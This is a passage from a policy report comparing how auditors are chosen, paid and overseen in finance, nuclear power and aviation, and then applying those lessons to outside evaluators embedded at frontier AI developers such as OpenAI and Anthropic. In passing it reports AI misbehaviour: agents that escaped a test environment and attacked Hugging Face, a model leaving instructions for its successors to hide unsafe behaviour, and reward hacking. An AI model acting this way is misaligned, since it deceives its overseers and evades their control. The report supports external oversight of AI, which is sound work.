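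Penalties have also fallen. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51, and its fines halved to around $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The PCAOB had finished most of those cases before its chair was forced out in July 2025.

KPMG weakened PCAOB inspections of its audits by hiring people from the PCAOB, obtaining stolen lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine, and altering its files before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating on staff exams.

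### Reviews that a British regulator orders

British financial regulators can order a review of a particular firm and set its scope. Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) require a report from an outside expert, called a "skilled person", when it has concerns about a bank, insurer or other regulated firm. The FCA's *Skilled person reviews* describes two ways to appoint the expert. The firm can nominate one, get the FCA's approval and sign the contract itself. Or the FCA can sign the contract, where appropriate after a tender in which it assesses candidates' competence and conflicts of interest. The firm pays in both cases.

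The FCA usually lets the firm under review nominate the expert. It ordered 31 reviews in 2025/26, 12 of them about financial crime. According to the FCA, the firm appointed the expert in 26 of these and the FCA did so in 5. In the three months to June 2026 the FCA ordered eight more reviews and did not contract with any of the experts itself.

A bank could nominate a consultancy known for gentle reports, but the FCA can refuse, and the consultancy needs the FCA's approval each time a firm nominates it. If the FCA noticed that a report had hidden problems, the consultancy might lose work throughout the industry, which should partly offset the temptation to please the bank. Eleven consultancies and other expert firms carried out all 31 reviews, so many of them have repeat business to protect. The FCA's figures don't show whether the experts that firms nominated were more lenient than those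 the FCA appointed itself.

The main weakness of these reviews is that the public rarely reads them. In 2016, for example, reviewers gave the FCA a report describing widespread mistreatment of struggling small businesses by a unit of the Royal Bank of Scotland. The FCA declined to publish it in full, and the businesses could not read the whole text until a parliamentary committee released it in February 2018.

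### Facebook's privacy assessments

A regulator gains little from outside assessments if the assessor relies on the company's own account, as Facebook's case shows. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, charged Facebook with misleading users about their privacy. In a 2011 settlement, which the FTC made final in 2012, Facebook agreed to have an outside professional assess its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose the assessor, subject to the FTC's approval, and paid for the assessments.

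The assessor, PwC, could rely heavily on what Facebook's management said about its own controls. PwC concluded that the controls were working effectively for the two years to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that the data of millions of its users had reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, without the users' consent, but the public did not find out until March 2018.

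In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order, which took effect in 2020. The assessor must now gather facts, take samples and run tests, and may not rely mainly on what management says. Facebook still pays the assessor but may not mislead it, and the FTC can remove an assessor it finds unsatisfactory. The assessor also reports every quarter to a committee of independent directors.

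Some evidence suggests the stricter rules helped. In 2023 the FTC said the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, serious enough to pose substantial risks to the public. Facebook's parent company, Meta, called the FTC's action a political stunt. The company paid the assessor under both orders, so a change in who pays can't explain the more critical findings. Other things had also changed, including the assessor and the amount of public attention, but the new duty to test the controls directly is a plausible reason.

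### English councils and the shortage of auditors

Most English councils, police authorities and fire authorities let an independent body, Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA), choose their auditors. PSAA hires private audit firms, assigns one to each member of its scheme, publishes a scale of fees and monitors the firms' independence, according to its *2025/26 audit fee scale*. PSAA's *How are audit fee levels set for each individual body?* adds that the scheme pools its costs, so all members get the rates PSAA negotiates in bulk.

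The auditor collects its fee from the council in four instalments, acting as PSAA's agent. The last instalment is due once the auditor has worked three-quarters of the planned hours, regardless of its opinion on the accounts. To charge extra for unexpected work, the auditor must justify the claim to PSAA. A council therefore can't replace a strict auditor with a lenient one or reward a favourable opinion with a higher fee.

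The audits stopped arriving on time. For the 2015–16 accounts, 97% of local bodies published audited figures by the deadline. The share had fallen to 45% for 2019–20 and 9% for 2020–21, according to *Progress update* (2023) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. For 2022–23 it was 1% (PSAA, 2026). The backlog reached almost 1,000 audits, according to the accountants' institute ICAEW (2026).

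The National Audit Office found several causes of the delays in council audits that had little to do with who appointed the auditor. Councils and audit firms both lacked experienced staff, and few accountants wanted a career in council audits. Auditors were also doing more work on each audit because of concerns about quality. The government had shortened the timetable shortly before the delays began, and the pandemic then slowed the work further. Most of the partners qualified to take the key decisions were over 50. Although 20 new partners registered from April 2021, the total on the register rose only from 98 to 99.

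When PSAA bought audits for 2023/24 to 2027/28, it tried to attract more firms by cutting the weight of price in a bid's score from 50% to 20% and setting aside smaller packages of work for newcomers. Three firms entered the market, but two left. The two largest suppliers' share of the work fell from 70% to 59%. PSAA warned councils to expect fees to rise by about 150%. PSAA's *Procurement outcome 2022* says that England, unlike the rest of the UK, has no auditor of last resort, which left PSAA entirely dependent on private firms.

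The government cleared the backlog by setting "backstop" dates by which councils had to publish their accounts, even if the auditor had not finished. An auditor who runs out of time issues a disclaimed opinion, which gives no view on whether the accounts are right. PSAA (2026) reported that, of 457 audits for 2024/25, 183 had clean opinions at the February 2026 backstop and 188 had opinions disclaimed because of the deadline. Another 43 had opinions qualified because of the deadline, meaning the auditor accepted the accounts except for certain items, and 36 had no opinion yet.

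The policy got most audit opinions issued on time. A minister told the UK Parliament that auditors had issued more than 91% of opinions for 2024/25 by the backstop deadline, up from 84% at the first backstop. But about two-fifths of councils had published accounts on which their auditor offered no assurance.

Disclaimed opinions are also hard to recover from, because each year's accounts start from the previous year's closing balances. MHCLG's *Ministerial letter to local audit firms*, from the ministry responsible for local government, concedes that the government can't meet its aim of clearing most of these opinions within two years. The head of the National Audit Office (2026) also disclaimed his opinion on the accounts of the whole UK public sector, for the third year running, because figures from too many English councils were missing or unaudited.

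Too much else changed at the same time to conclude from this record that independent appointment causes delays. The record does show that an appointing body needs other powers too. PSAA couldn't change what an audit had to cover, tell auditors when to do the work, or get councils the money for higher fees. The National Audit Office wrote the code auditors had to follow, another body set the accounting rules, and the Financial Reporting Council, a regulator, judged the quality of the work. If the regulator demanded more evidence, PSAA had to find firms willing to collect it.

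In 2026 Parliament created a Local Audit Office to combine several of these jobs. It will appoint auditors, oversee the quality of their work and coordinate the system, according to the government's guidance *Local audit reform*. When the plan was still a bill, the law firm Stone King (2025) noted that the office would also set fees and pay the auditors. The reform also allows for public provision of audits, which could give England the auditor of last resort it has lacked. If the office carries out audits, it must by law arrange for independent people to inspect them.

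### Inspectors who work inside nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally has at least two resident inspectors working full time at each operating nuclear power plant. They can walk around without notice, watch maintenance, attend meetings and talk to staff. They resemble embedded auditors, except that they are government employees and the plant's operator can't refuse to let them back in.

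Congress makes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it licenses, through annual fees and hourly charges for inspections. A nuclear plant pays for its own inspections, but it pays the agency, and the inspector's salary doesn't depend on the findings. The NRC also normally moves resident inspectors to another site within seven years so that they don't become too close to the plant's staff.

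None of this prevented a dangerous lapse at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In early 2002, workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining still held back the hot, pressurised cooling water. The corrosion had developed over years while resident inspectors were on site.

The NRC also missed a chance to find the damage sooner. In late 2001 its staff wanted the plant to shut for an inspection by the end of the year, because similar reactors had developed cracks, but the agency let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had done so largely to spare the operator expense. The operator had also given the NRC misleading information, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. A regulator that doesn't depend on a company for money can thus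 still give too much weight to the company's costs, and the company can deceive it even when it has people on site every day.

### Insurers and investors who pay for the check

Someone who stands to lose money if an inspection is wrong has a reason to want an accurate one. Steam boilers exploded often in nineteenth-century America, and in 1866 a group of businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. The company inspected the boilers it insured, and if it passed one that then exploded, it had to pay the claim. Many states now accept an insurer's inspection in place of a government one if the inspector holds an official commission and the state receives the results.

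The boiler's owner still chooses the insurer and pays the premium. But shopping for a lenient inspector is less of a problem than with garages, because an insurer that passes bad boilers will lose money on them. In terms of the inequality, the auditor bears a loss from a false report even when nobody proves it false.

Insurers care only about the losses they cover. If a policy pays at most $10 million for an accident that could do $1 billion of damage, the insurer has little financial reason to spend more on inspection than it would to avoid a $10 million loss. Dropping a risky client may also be cheaper than getting the problem fixed. Boiler explosions did become much rarer, but better steel, engineering codes and state laws arrived over the same decades, so it is hard to say how much of the decline was due to insurers.

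Investors also bear the losses on bad bonds, and until the 1970s they paid agencies such as Moody's and S&P for ratings. An agency that rated borrowers too generously risked losing its subscribers. But subscribers could easily share a rating or photocopy the whole report, and people who got it free had little reason to subscribe. This free-riding is one common explanation of why the agencies began to charge issuers instead.

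Funding rating agencies through subscriptions has remained difficult. Three of the agencies registered with the SEC in 2011 had traditionally relied mostly on subscribers. Two of them had recently begun to seek more business from issuers, apparently in securities backed by pools of loans, according to Hamilton (2011), who summarises an SEC report. The SEC's staff had concerns about every registered agency, whether issuers or subscribers paid it.

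Investors may not always want accurate ratings, either. A fund that already owns a bond will dislike a downgrade because it lowers the bond's resale price. A manager who is allowed to buy only highly rated bonds has some reason to prefer a generous agency, since its ratings leave more bonds to choose from.

### The board that would have assigned rating agencies

After the financial crisis of 2008, in which many highly rated mortgage securities collapsed, Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker proposed taking the choice of rating agency away from issuers. A new board, made up mostly of investors, would pick the agency that gave each new structured product (a security built from many loans) its first rating. The board could pick by lottery or favour agencies whose past ratings had proved accurate. Issuers would still pay, and they could buy further ratings from any agency.

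The Senate passed the proposal in May 2010, but the final Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to study it first. After the study, the SEC essentially had to set up the system unless it found a better alternative, as Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) explains.

The SEC's staff delivered the study, *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings*, in December 2012. The Commission itself expressed no view on it. According to the law firm Orrick, the staff considered three options: creating the assignment board, changing an existing rule that lets agencies the issuer didn't hire see its data and publish their own ratings, and finding other payment methods that would reward accuracy. The staff recommended discussing all three at a public roundtable, which the SEC held on 14 May 2013. The SEC never created the board.

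Critics objected that someone would have to decide which agencies were accurate, which is hard because a security may take many years to default and a whole class of them may fail together in one crisis. If the board assigned work by lottery, they argued, weak agencies would get as much as strong ones and have less reason to improve. Investors might also treat an assigned rating as government-approved and do less checking of their own.

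But these were reasons to design the board carefully, and they don't fully explain why nothing happened. Congress set a deadline for the study but not for the rule, so the SEC could leave the proposal unadopted by continuing to consider it. The agencies and issuers who liked the existing system could keep it without having to win the argument.

### Boeing's employees as the regulator's inspectors

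The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that new American aircraft are safe, but it lets some of the manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. At Boeing, these "authorized representatives" were supposed to act for the FAA, but Boeing paid them and managed their careers.

Brundage and colleagues, drawing on official investigations, say that this delegation grew until Boeing itself certified 96% of the 737 MAX's parts. In internal surveys, 39% of the representatives said they had felt undue pressure from management, and 29% said they feared consequences for reporting safety concerns.

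The FAA also lacked the expertise to supervise them properly, partly because it couldn't match industry salaries. The agency wrongly classified a new flight control system as low-risk. When technical experts raised concerns, managers who cared about Boeing's timetable often overruled them. The system could push the aircraft's nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and it played a central part in two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.

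In 2020 Congress limited how far aircraft manufacturers could certify critical systems themselves and strengthened protection for whistleblowers. By then foreign regulators had lost some trust in the FAA, and began to conduct their own reviews instead of accepting its findings automatically.

The FAA's shortage of experts helps explain why it delegated so much and why it couldn't tell when the delegation was failing. Some reliance on company staff may be unavoidable, since they know the design best, but it becomes dangerous when the regulator no longer has enough experts to understand what those staff tell it.

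### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | Who appoints? | Who pays? | Who receives the report? | Who can punish the auditor? | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company accounts | The company's audit committee | The company | The committee and investors | The committee can replace it; the PCAOB and SEC can fine it | Outsiders can't tell better audits from softer inspections |
| UK skilled person reviews | Usually the firm, with FCA approval | The firm | The FCA and the firm | The FCA can refuse future nominations | The public seldom sees the report |
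| Facebook's privacy assessments | Facebook, with FTC approval | Facebook | The FTC and Facebook | The FTC can remove it, under the later order | Too much reliance on management's word, under the first order |
| English council accounts | PSAA | The council, on PSAA's scale | The council and the public | PSAA and the Financial Reporting Council | Too few auditors |
| US nuclear plants | The NRC | Operators, through compulsory fees | The NRC | The NRC | Too much concern for the operator's costs |
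| Boiler insurance | The insurer, which the owner chooses | The owner, through the premium | The insurer and often the state | The insurer; the state can withdraw the inspector's commission | No incentive to prevent losses beyond the policy |
| Investor-paid bond ratings | The agency decides what to rate | Subscribers | Subscribers | Subscribers can leave; the SEC can penalise it | Free-riding |
| Franken–Wicker board | The board | The issuer | Investors | The board could assign it less work | The SEC never set it up |
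| Boeing's delegated certification | Boeing, under FAA rules | Boeing | The FAA | Boeing's managers | Pressure on staff and weak supervision |

When an auditor no longer answers to the company, whoever it answers to becomes a target for capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Companies can hire the regulator's staff or lobby the politicians who control its budget. Dividing the work among several bodies makes capture harder, because a company must then win over all of them, but it also leaves nobody clearly in charge, as English councils discovered. Publishing reports may be a better protection, since outsiders can then judge whether the regulator acted on what it learned. Some information needs to stay secret, but requiring the regulator to explain each deletion would at least let readers see that something was removed.

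Expertise conflicts with independence because the people who best understand a complicated technology mostly work for the companies that build it. A regulator that refuses to hire them may not understand what it is inspecting, while one that hires them may get staff who expect to return to those companies. Limiting inspectors to seven years at a nuclear plant reduces the risk that they befriend its staff, but it also removes people who have spent years learning how that plant works.

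Good checks are also expensive. According to the FCA, the 19 skilled person reviews that finished in 2025/26 cost £47.6 million. Their average cost of £2.5 million is well above the starting price of an AAL-2 audit. Paying less can be worse, because poorly paid auditors cut corners, as in Gujarat, or leave the market.

A compulsory levy prevents free-riding, since every company in the industry has to contribute. Levies have funded both the PCAOB and the NRC for decades. However, a levy normally needs a law, and the companies that pay it will have an ongoing reason to argue for a lower one.

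Lawmakers can require audits much faster than anyone can train auditors. Councils in England couldn't find enough auditors even though they had a long-established profession to draw on. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on evaluating frontier AI for safety at specialised nonprofits and government institutes. If a government required audits of every developer by a fixed date, it could get reports that arrive on time but give no assurance, the AI equivalent of a disclaimed opinion.

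## How AI developers choose, pay and admit their auditors

A frontier AI developer usually chooses its own auditors, decides what they may see and reads their report before the public does. It often doesn't pay them. Some of the best-known auditors are nonprofits that take no fee for examining a developer, but they still depend on the developer for access and negotiate the terms in private contracts.

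### Testing a model just before release

Until 2026, developers that wanted an outside assessment typically gave an evaluator access to a model they were about to release. OpenAI says it has done this since it launched GPT-4 in 2023, and that the outside teams use their own methods. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), which collects companies' answers to a safety questionnaire, OpenAI stated that it had given outside testers early checkpoints (copies saved during training) of its o3 model, as well as the versions it was considering for launch. It named METR, Apollo and the testing firm Pattern Labs as partners. Later in 2025, it arranged a broad set of tests for GPT-5, covering areas such as deception, cyberattacks and how long the model could work by itself.

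According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluators often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before the model's public release. This is compatible with evaluators getting access early in launch preparations, because that stage can still be late in the model's development.

Apollo thinks that testing a model only shortly before release misses too many risks. A company's staff may use the model long before then, and during that time it could, for example, tamper with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every place where the model runs, and testing the model alone can't reveal those. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo argues that the Hugging Face attack arose so early in development that no test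 of a final checkpoint could have caught it.

An evaluator working this way can refuse to vouch for a model but can't stop its release. *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's list of its assessments, has two entries for 5 February 2026. Apollo reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had near-perfect scores on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research, above the human baselines. Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Both companies released their models that day.

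### Where the auditors' money comes from

METR relies on donations. CNBC (2026) reports that in August METR announced commitments of about $71 million from the previous six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The comparison exaggerates the growth if the commitments are spread over several years. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits.

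An auditor funded by donations depends on its donors instead of the developers it audits. A donor may own shares in a developer, or may want to hear that AI is more dangerous than it is. But a donor doesn't usually lose money when an auditor criticises a company, so pressure from donors should be weaker and less predictable than pressure from a client.

Computing power is harder to classify. Testing a large model thousands of times is expensive, and a small nonprofit may be unable to afford it unless the developer pays. If the auditor uses the computing power only for the audit, on the developer's own machines, it gains nothing it can use elsewhere. Credits that the auditor can use for its other research are closer to a gift, and the developer can withdraw them. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI is of the first kind. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*,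 the organisation and its staff accept no payment, while OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices, infrastructure and temporary desks.

Apollo Research's income has been more mixed. In 2024 it described a contract with the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) to develop tests for deception, alongside work with several AI companies that included looking for weaknesses in an OpenAI service before its release. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was leaving the charity that had housed it to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a declared public purpose. It called this the best way to reduce extreme risks from AI. A company can raise money from investors and sell products, and Apollo now offers a monitoring tool called Watcher. If AI developers became important customers for Watcher, Apollo would have a commercial reason not to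 offend them. It published norms on conflicts of interest in November 2025, shortly before announcing the change.

Other evaluators are ordinary businesses. Vals AI, which builds tests of how well models do industry-specific work, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, CNBC reports. Its investors will want it to keep growing, which is harder if the companies whose models it ranks dislike it.

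Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field lacks a viable business model. An auditor has to consider whether it will stop getting work after an unfavourable report. He also said that auditors need more than financial independence.

### The investigators OpenAI invited in

METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR accepted no payment from OpenAI for the work, but the investigation shows how much an unpaid auditor can still depend on the company.

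According to Mother Jones, OpenAI at first gave the investigators only two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. So after the second day, they could continue only if OpenAI wanted them to. There is no sign that they softened anything to get the later invitations, and their report was unflattering. But a company that disliked what it heard in the first two days could have ended the visit there.

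Another weakness was that the team relied on AI models to analyse the evidence. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote afterwards that the models' analyses often left out key details, were wrong or overconfident, or were very hard to understand. He added that researchers lacked good ways to understand what many AI agents are doing when they work together.

With more days on site, the investigators could have checked more of the evidence themselves. But even an auditor with unlimited access would face the problem Greenblatt describes.

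### The pledges of September

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first pledge to embed evaluators with an employee's access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed the same day. Altman's words were "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Neither phrase makes clear which employee's access the evaluators would get. At OpenAI, a new sales recruit and the head of safety research can open very different files.

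Several organisations soon published more precise ideas. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published on 21 September by a research institute that studies AI policy, recommends that developers start at once and cover at least three subjects:

- how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally
- the security controls and permissions that limit those agents
- whether its models are aligned

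GovAI wants the assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating a concern.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) followed nine days later. It proposes that the developer state its safety claims and the evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Apollo warned that the pledges might achieve little if evaluators lacked sufficient access or resources, or if their findings did not much influence the company's decisions. In October, METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. It wrote that outside researchers would ideally have the same access to infrastructure and code, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions.

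OpenAI said in October that it was finalising its contracts. It had just dismissed three safety researchers. Two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The main terms differ considerably.

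| Auditor | Subject | Extent | Main access | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and results, monitoring records | The public, through two reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed | One very large training run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope | Checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour and monitoring records from that run | The public, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
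| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | The public, for results on released models; a board committee for everything |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | A continuing collaboration | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly OpenAI's researchers; some findings for the public |

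Apollo has the clearest task. It will assess four claims that thezvi quotes from OpenAI's post. The claims are that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

No number of clean records could fully prove the claim about internal use, because a single confirmed attempt would refute it. A favourable verdict can therefore be no stronger than the sample Apollo sees. The agreement limits that sample to certain models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Within those limits, Apollo will get a lot of material, including relevant code, the models' reasoning during training where available, and the rewards they received. It can also query intermediate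 checkpoints itself.

OpenAI has already observed the kind of behaviour Apollo is looking for. It reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

Apollo Research has worked with OpenAI before, which helps it understand its findings faster but also gives it a relationship to protect. Still, their joint work has produced results that a company focused on good publicity would not have chosen. One study found that as training went on, models could increasingly favour what the automated grader rewarded over what the user or OpenAI's leaders had asked for.

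METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many ways of doing a task and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward, so a badly designed reward can teach it to cheat. METR may set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the run, but it can't choose to examine a different run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is less than METR proposed in October, and the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin called the scope extremely narrow. The choice of run is sensible, though, because a new and very large training run is a likely place for unfamiliar problems to appear.

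Transluce will assess OpenAI's own checks for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task as intended). OpenAI publishes claims based partly on these checks, and a good score means little if the checks are poor. Transluce's staff will read the models' raw written reasoning, including that of at least one model OpenAI uses only internally, and may bring some of their own tools. They can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

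Six weeks from early December is a short time for such a task, and it includes Christmas and New Year. Transluce calls the pilot a first step. It and OpenAI plan another assessment in early 2027, which would last about eight weeks and cover more models, as well as how test results inform decisions to release them. That could be more revealing than the pilot, because a test does no good if managers ignore the result. But Transluce and OpenAI have not finalised the details.

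Goodfire's work looks least like an audit. Its researchers will monitor training runs, help fix undesired behaviour and improve alignment, which thezvi says seems a lot like contract work. If Goodfire helps to correct a model, it will be poorly placed to judge whether the correction worked. American law limits the services an accounting firm can sell to a company it audits for much the same reason. The Information, a technology news site, has reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, though a client's interest in buying it makes their relationship unusual.

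Goodfire's help is still valuable for safety. A developer needs both people who find and fix faults before release and people who tell outsiders about them. OpenAI has announced both kinds of work under one name.

### What the public will be able to read

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI will see it in advance and can ask for the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Almost everything an embedded auditor learns is non-public, so as written, this would let OpenAI object to nearly any of the evidence that makes the pilot worth doing. Transluce may tell readers if these restrictions had a meaningful effect on its conclusions.

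The agreement also prevents Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because if Transluce found that OpenAI's tests work well on released models but badly on an internal one, it could publish only the results for the released models.

The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can raise concerns with the committee directly, and can also bring it disputes about access or redactions that OpenAI's staff and executives don't resolve. OpenAI has said that the committee can delay the release of a model, so it could act on a bad report. But its members, like those of an American company's audit committee, are directors of the organisation being examined. Transluce's terms don't provide for sending the full report to a regulator.

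Apollo negotiated a somewhat better clause on redactions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for one of Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI may also withhold material from Apollo because sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it makes OpenAI look bad.

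A rule about motives is hard to enforce. A chart that embarrasses OpenAI may also contain trade secrets, and Apollo would struggle to show which of the two had prompted OpenAI to object. Apollo's best protection is its right to explain the limits of its work. If Apollo writes that it couldn't test a claim because OpenAI withheld the records, readers can at least stop treating that claim as verified.

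OpenAI's published protocols also cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the disclosure period before publication. Cooling-off periods usually make people wait before they move between a watchdog and the company it watches. They matter because the field is so small that an evaluator's most likely next employer may be the company it is evaluating.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic has been more open than OpenAI about the problem of funding auditors, but its payment arrangement is the one that most invites suspicion. In September it announced that employees of Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, would work inside the company to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic is paying for this directly, which it justified by the importance and urgency of the work. It said there was no settled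 system for funding independent evaluation and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

Unlike a ten-person startup, Accenture is large enough to lose Anthropic's assessment fee without much harm. But it has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to bring Anthropic's Claude models to Accenture's corporate clients. Income from that partnership could be worth far more to Accenture than the fee, much as consulting contracts were sometimes worth more to accounting firms than the audits.

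CNBC reported in October that Anthropic was also talking to METR and other nonprofits that planned to use their own funds to try out "elements" of embedded evaluation. If those talks succeed, Anthropic will have both auditors it pays and auditors who fund themselves working inside the company. Readers could then compare how critical the two groups are, though only roughly, because the groups would be examining different subjects.

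Google and Meta have disclosed less about outside auditors working inside their companies for long periods. Both took part in the pilot for METR's Frontier Risk Report. The pilot began in February 2026, according to Foxxe Labs' *Frontier AI Labs Launch Coordinated Misalignment Risk Assessment Initiative*. When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said it had obtained independent assessments from several firms, including Apollo. Neither the pilot nor those assessments placed a team inside Google for months.

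### How far OpenAI's agreements fall short

Transluce says the access it will get is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Because Transluce had an incentive to make its own agreement sound impressive, this is strong evidence that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise so far. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers and formerly OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

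Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Old messages can reveal that staff didn't believe some of the arguments a company chose to put in its written safety case. They also contain private remarks and unrelated secrets, so a company has some good reasons to keep outsiders from reading them. But an employee-like auditor would need at least a way to search them for a particular subject.

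thezvi raises a deeper objection, that none of the four assessments is about whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. By Brundage and colleagues' definition, then, most of what OpenAI agreed to in November is model evaluation with unusually good access, and not a full audit. Apollo's work on internal use and METR's possible second assessment come closest to examining the company's conduct.

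Measured against GovAI's recommendations, the four agreements cover alignment thoroughly and monitoring in part. None focuses mainly on the security controls and permissions meant to contain agents, even though the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a closed test environment. The fixed-length pilots are also far from continuous.

OpenAI defends itself partly by arguing that the access is better than critics admit. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI's post, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, describes access to source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Outsiders rarely had any of this before 2026. OpenAI also says the agreements support its commitments under the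 White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between the US government and AI companies.

OpenAI also replied that this is only a first phase and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. Its spokesperson Gaby Raila said the company expected to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learned. Anthropic had also said in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

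Nobody had the authority to impose a standard, but by November OpenAI could choose from GovAI's recommendations, Apollo's principles and METR's proposal. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, had also published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for their work. Transluce will use it to document the terms of its pilot. The lack of an agreed standard explains why OpenAI had to make choices, but not why it chose to give less access than Altman had promised.

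Security better explains some of the limits. People who can read a developer's source code and query its most dangerous models could leak them or make mistakes while testing them. ITPro has reported that misconfigurations at the testing firm Irregular led to AI incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. These risks justify screening auditors carefully and having them work on the company's premises. They have little bearing on whether an admitted auditor may examine a second training run or publish a conclusion about an internal model.

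OpenAI also approves the members of Transluce's team in advance, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It could use the same power to keep out a researcher known for asking awkward questions. But OpenAI chose credible organisations, as even thezvi accepts. A company looking for the most lenient auditor would probably not have picked METR a few months after its report on Hugging Face.

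It will be easy to check in 2027 whether the pilots were a first phase, as claimed. They will look like a cautious beginning if the follow-up with Transluce goes ahead with the broader access described and METR gets its second assessment. If these plans lapse after the public has lost interest, Korbak's reading will look right.

### Pressure on auditors who take no fee

Auditors have begun to say publicly that they feel they need to stay on good terms with developers. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that the companies would want to keep working with them. A state legislator had earlier said that evaluators privately described much the same pressure.

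Saurous's statement carries particular weight because METR doesn't depend on fees. Its donors can make up for a lost contract, but they can't give it access to an unreleased OpenAI model. Without such access, METR could still write about AI, but it couldn't produce the kind of report that made it well known.

Auditors who feel pressure do not necessarily write biased reports. No one has checked AI auditors' findings against an independent second inspection, as Duflo and colleagues did for pollution auditors in Gujarat, so the size of any bias is unknown. The AI auditors' willingness to publicise the limits of their agreements is modestly encouraging. But they are small organisations auditing very rich companies. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, while the leading developers employ thousands of people.

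More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards to protect independent evaluation, Jefferson Public Radio reports. The signatories included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. They urged developers to rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control, disclose their conflicts of interest and take meaningful steps to reduce them. They also suggested giving several groups the same access as a developer's own safety staff.

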